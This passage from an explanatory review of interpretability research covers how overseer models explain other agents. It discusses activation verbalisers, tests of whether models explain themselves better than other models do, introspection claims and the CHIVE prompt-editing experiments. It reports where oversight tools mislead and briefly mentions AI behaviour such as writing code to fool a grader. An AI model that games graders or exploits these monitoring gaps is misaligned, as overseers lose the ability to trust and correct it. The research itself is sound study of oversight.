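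The judge's success stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of NLA training, and none of the changes that made the NLA better at other tasks helped. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, even a verbaliser that reported an activation perfectly could fail to answer the operator's "why".

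### Specialists that are not language models

The controls in these experiments would work for any kind of agent. For the search-and-rescue engineers, an overseer would first explain a move from the state alone, as the text-only baseline did. It would then explain the same move with activations from a network trained to search, and again with activations from one trained to rescue. If all three explanations were the same, the activations would have contributed nothing. Projection is also a risk with any agent, because it comes from the verbaliser's general knowledge rather than the type of network it reads.

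The idea that a verbaliser could read such a network well enough to explain its goals is conjecture. The verbalisers described here all read language models, and most began as copies of the model they read. Researchers have connected a chess network to a language model, but they have not established that the resulting commentary gives the network's reasons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer beyond transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, among the open problems in research on how networks work internally.

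An adapter for a game-playing agent would also need training data. Adapters for language models learn by rebuilding the input text, but a CoinRun agent has no input text, so someone would have to write descriptions of its situations. If they wrote "heading for the coin" for every training level, the verbaliser would learn to produce that description even for an agent that was only going right. An NLA would have the same problem at the start, since it also needs written descriptions before it can train on reconstruction.

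Researchers could instead limit the descriptions to what is on the screen, such as "coin at the far right, gap ahead". They could then train one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end and another with the coin in random places, and show both a level with the coin at the end. Both agents would run right. If the verbaliser described one agent as seeking the coin and the other as running right, and tests with the coin moved confirmed this, it would have found a difference in the activations that could not be seen from behaviour on the original level.

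## Models explaining themselves and models explaining others

An overseer is usually a different model from the agent it explains. To measure how this affects the explanations, researchers can train several models, including a copy of the target, to explain the same target using the same examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* to test the *privileged access hypothesis*, which predicts that the copy will give the most accurate explanations. (This group, led by Belinda Li, is not the one that ran the experiments with mismatched facts.) Barez and colleagues list the privileged access hypothesis among the core hypotheses in research on how neural networks work internally.

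### Five explainers for one target

The target model was Llama 3.1 8B. Each of its activations reflects many properties of the text at once, so the researchers trained the explainers on simpler pieces called *features*. They got these from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits an activation into a small number of parts. Each feature is a list of numbers that corresponds to some kind of text, such as city names, and has a short label in a public database.

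1. The software inserts a feature into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, in a question such as "What does x mean at layer 12?"
2. The explainer learns to write the database's label.
3. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, training also fits an adapter between the two models.

Another language model reads each description and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word in a set of texts. The description's score is the correlation between those predictions and the target's real responses, multiplied by 100. The researchers tested the explainers on features held out of training and on whole activations, which none of the explainers had seen in training. The table also shows how similar each explainer's activations were to the target's when both read the same text.

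| Explainer | Similarity to target | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | – | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 21.5% | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| No explainer, label of the most similar training feature | – | 33.7 | 38.9 |

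On new features, every explainer came within six points of the target. On whole activations, Qwen and the unaligned 70B model did worse than looking up the nearest label. The disadvantage of being a different model was therefore largest where training had provided no examples, which is also where an overseer most needs to be right about an agent.

### Why similarity mattered more than capability

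Llama 3.1 70B is much more capable than the target, but activations have meaning only within the network that produced them. The target already responds to its own activations, while another model has to learn what they mean from the training examples.

To give the 70B model a better start, the researchers ran both models on the same texts and fitted the adapter to bring the target's converted activations as close as possible to the 70B model's own. They then trained it as before. Its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8, closing 57% of the gap to the target, which suggests that much of its earlier failure came from how the activations were converted.

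Similarity also reduces the training data needed. With under 1% of the training features, the target reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, compared with 46% for Qwen.

Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, did as well as the target itself, so the results don't show that a model knows itself in a way no other model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this kind of advantage to architecture, since a model automatically works with its own representations and any other model has to be aligned first. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an earlier test, on judgements about language, in which similarity between models also explained most of the apparent self-knowledge.

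Capability still matters among closely related models. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version matched the database's labels better (57.1 out of 100) than the target did (43.5), and Llama scored 34.5.

Those labels are unreliable. The researchers read 100 descriptions that had scored zero for agreement with the database and found the explainer at fault in only about 27. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its database label was technical terms about computing, but the explainer correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts.

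### Predicting the result of an experiment

A feature's description covers what it responds to, but not what it causes. Li and colleagues therefore trained explainers on two further tasks.

In *activation patching*, the researchers replace some of the target's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In *input ablation*, the target answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

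| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7% | 56.7% |

Each target model explained itself better than other models explained it, but only after training. Before training, Qwen's explanations of itself were correct for 5.0% of the patching results and 8.9% of the hint results.

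A model's advantage in explaining itself may depend little on inspecting its own activations. Qwen trained on the patching task without seeing the inserted activation still scored 59.9%, above the 54.1% Llama scored with it. The hint task provides no activations, and a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by trying the question itself. *Looking Inward* (2024), which compared models with other models trained to predict them, proposes this kind of self-simulation as a possible mechanism. Its models predicted themselves better than other models did, but only on simple tasks, and the advantage disappeared on some tasks with longer responses.

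Projection is harmless in self-simulation, where the overseer is a copy of the agent. The overseer's assumptions are also the agent's, because M_O and M_A are the same. A different kind of overseer can follow the same procedure and get the wrong answer, because its assumptions may differ from the agent's.

### The same answer for different reasons

Mayne and colleagues compared explanations in ordinary English using their *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes. Predictors guessed GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them, so the NSG is (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750, or about 0.35.

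Most questions came from widely used datasets, such as records of heart patients or descriptions of employees. The related question was usually another entry in the same dataset that differed in one or two details. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from the explainer's family. The table shows averages for three models per family.

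| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another family's explanation | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The advantage is consistent but small. Explanations from other families provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, probably because these models have learned much the same things about heart disease and office jobs. A game-playing network trained only on its own score may share far fewer of an overseer's assumptions, so more of the benefit could be lost.

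In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Sonnet to a combination of her low pay, junior position, age and education. The related question described someone with more education who had been there longer. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer to this question right after reading its own explanation, but they all got it wrong after reading Sonnet's, which was sensible and fitted the original answer but did not give GPT-5.2's reasons.

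In every swap, however, the substitute explanation was another model's account of its own answer, so Sonnet wasn't trying to explain GPT-5.2. An overseer that knew it was explaining GPT-5.2 and had seen some of that model's other decisions might have done better. The experiment therefore measures how much worse explanations are under pure projection, when the overseer assumes that the agent reasons the way the overseer does.

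### Could the reasoning trace explain the advantage?

Many current models write out their working before they answer. A model that explains itself can read this *reasoning trace*, while the model that supplied the substitute explanation did not have it. The self-explaining model's advantage might then come from having read this extra text.

Mayne and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole cause. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such traces, but their own explanations still did better. That advantage shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers included all the Gemma models. The researchers also varied how much reasoning two other models did.

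| Reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, advantage in points | GPT-5.2, advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 8.9 |
| Low | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| High | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Sonnet's advantage was larger with reasoning on, so its reasoning trace may have helped. GPT-5.2's advantage was largest with reasoning off, but that estimate is imprecise (95% interval 4.5 to 13.2).

Ruling out the trace doesn't show that the models observe their own processing. GPT-5.2 may give weight to length of service whenever it considers such a case, including when it writes the explanation. Giving only the question and answer to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 would help distinguish these possibilities. If the copy's explanations were just as useful, the advantage would come from sharing the same model and wouldn't require any record of the original decision.

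### A setting that models couldn't report

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking Google's Gemini to write something and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. One correct answer looked like a simple case of introspection.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) repeated the task and added a comparison with other models. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the reports followed the style of the text, so a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the actual setting. Any model could use the same assumption,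 that crazy text means high temperature, to judge any other model.

Song and colleagues conclude that a self-report should count as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could work out using the same amount of computation or less. The temperature task is a hard test because the software applies the temperature setting after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network may have no internal sign of the setting to report. Failure on this task is therefore weak evidence about whether models can report their reasons, but it does show how easily a report based on general knowledge can be mistaken for self-knowledge.

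### Editing the prompt and running the model again

For most of an agent's decisions, nobody has a list of the true causes to check an explanation against. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that finds causes by experiment.

1. It runs the target on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. A second language model reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour.
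3. That model proposes causes and tests them, usually with 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, runs the target again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code named the two inputs "max" and "min", although they don't work as a maximum and minimum. These names caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses when CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

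The written explanations may still be incomplete or partly wrong, so the researchers use only the measured results as an answer key. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to spot because each names a cause that the investigating model thought worth testing. Each investigation for the answer key cost about $2.

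The researchers then tested whether reading the target's activations helps predict these results. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder. Its score is how often it rated a true claim above a false one. It scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. The tools did not improve GPT-5.5's score either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the NLA.

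The tools affected the predictions, helping in some cases and misleading in others. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped the behaviour, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about listing famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the NLA, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

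The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims. In a summary published by Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. They also note that the behaviours in this test were fairly simple, and that the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader.

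### Conflicting results on self-prediction

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's answer key to test directly for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical sets of about 24,000 claims, first about Qwen and then about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did.

Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with essentially the same pair of models, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may take more training to appear when the behaviour is more varied. Another possible reason is that a model can more easily simulate which letter it would choose without a hint than how an edit would change a long response.

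Other studies also disagree. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations had no consistent advantage and that the explainer's general capability mattered at least as much. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well, so they would fail the replacement test. *Me, Myself, and π*, however, reports that leading models predict their own behaviour better than their peers do.

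*Introspective Coupling* (2026) provides some of the most interesting positive evidence. Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so that the training examples describe how it used to behave. The model's explanations nevertheless matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. This resembles a successful replacement test, because the explanations changed with the agent even though the model hadn't been trained to update them.

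### A specialist that can't speak

A specialist agent that plays CoinRun or acts as the engineer in a search-and-rescue task can't explain itself, so the overseer has to be another model. Developers could align the two networks, train an explainer closely related to the specialist, or experiment on the specialist.

Alignment requires inputs that both networks can process. The two Llamas could process the same texts, but an overseer for CoinRun would have to process the same screens as the agent. If the coin were always at the end of the level, the adapter could match the agent's response to the end of the level with the overseer's representation of a coin, which would introduce projection. Placing the coin randomly would reduce that risk. Even between the two Llamas, 43% of the gap on whole activations remained after alignment.

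A closely related explainer would start as a copy of the specialist, with a language component added. The copy would share the specialist's representations, but the words would come from the new component, which could introduce other assumptions. But the explainer's training examples could come from experiments, as they did in the patching and hint tasks. The developers could hide the rubble from the engineer's input, record whether the engineer still goes east, and train the explainer to predict the result, which would avoid rewarding it for giving the reasons people expect.

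Experiments can also replace the explainer's guess. Suppose the engineer goes east, towards some rubble with an unexplored room beyond it. The software could rerun the situation once with the rubble removed and once with the far room already explored. If the engineer still goes east in the first case but not in the second, the unexplored room was the reason for this move. Each edit should change only one thing and leave a situation that the specialist could plausibly have met in training. Otherwise, the specialist may just be reacting to the strangeness of the edit.

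This approach can test only the causes that somebody thinks of, but language models are good at suggesting them. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models plain descriptions of four puzzling behaviours that researchers had investigated with NLAs, including Claude's planning of a rhyme. For each behaviour, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An overseer can therefore use its general knowledge to propose causes, then rerun the specialist to decide between them. Rerunning is straightforward in a simulator but much harder with a physical robot, because somebody has to restore the corridor each time.
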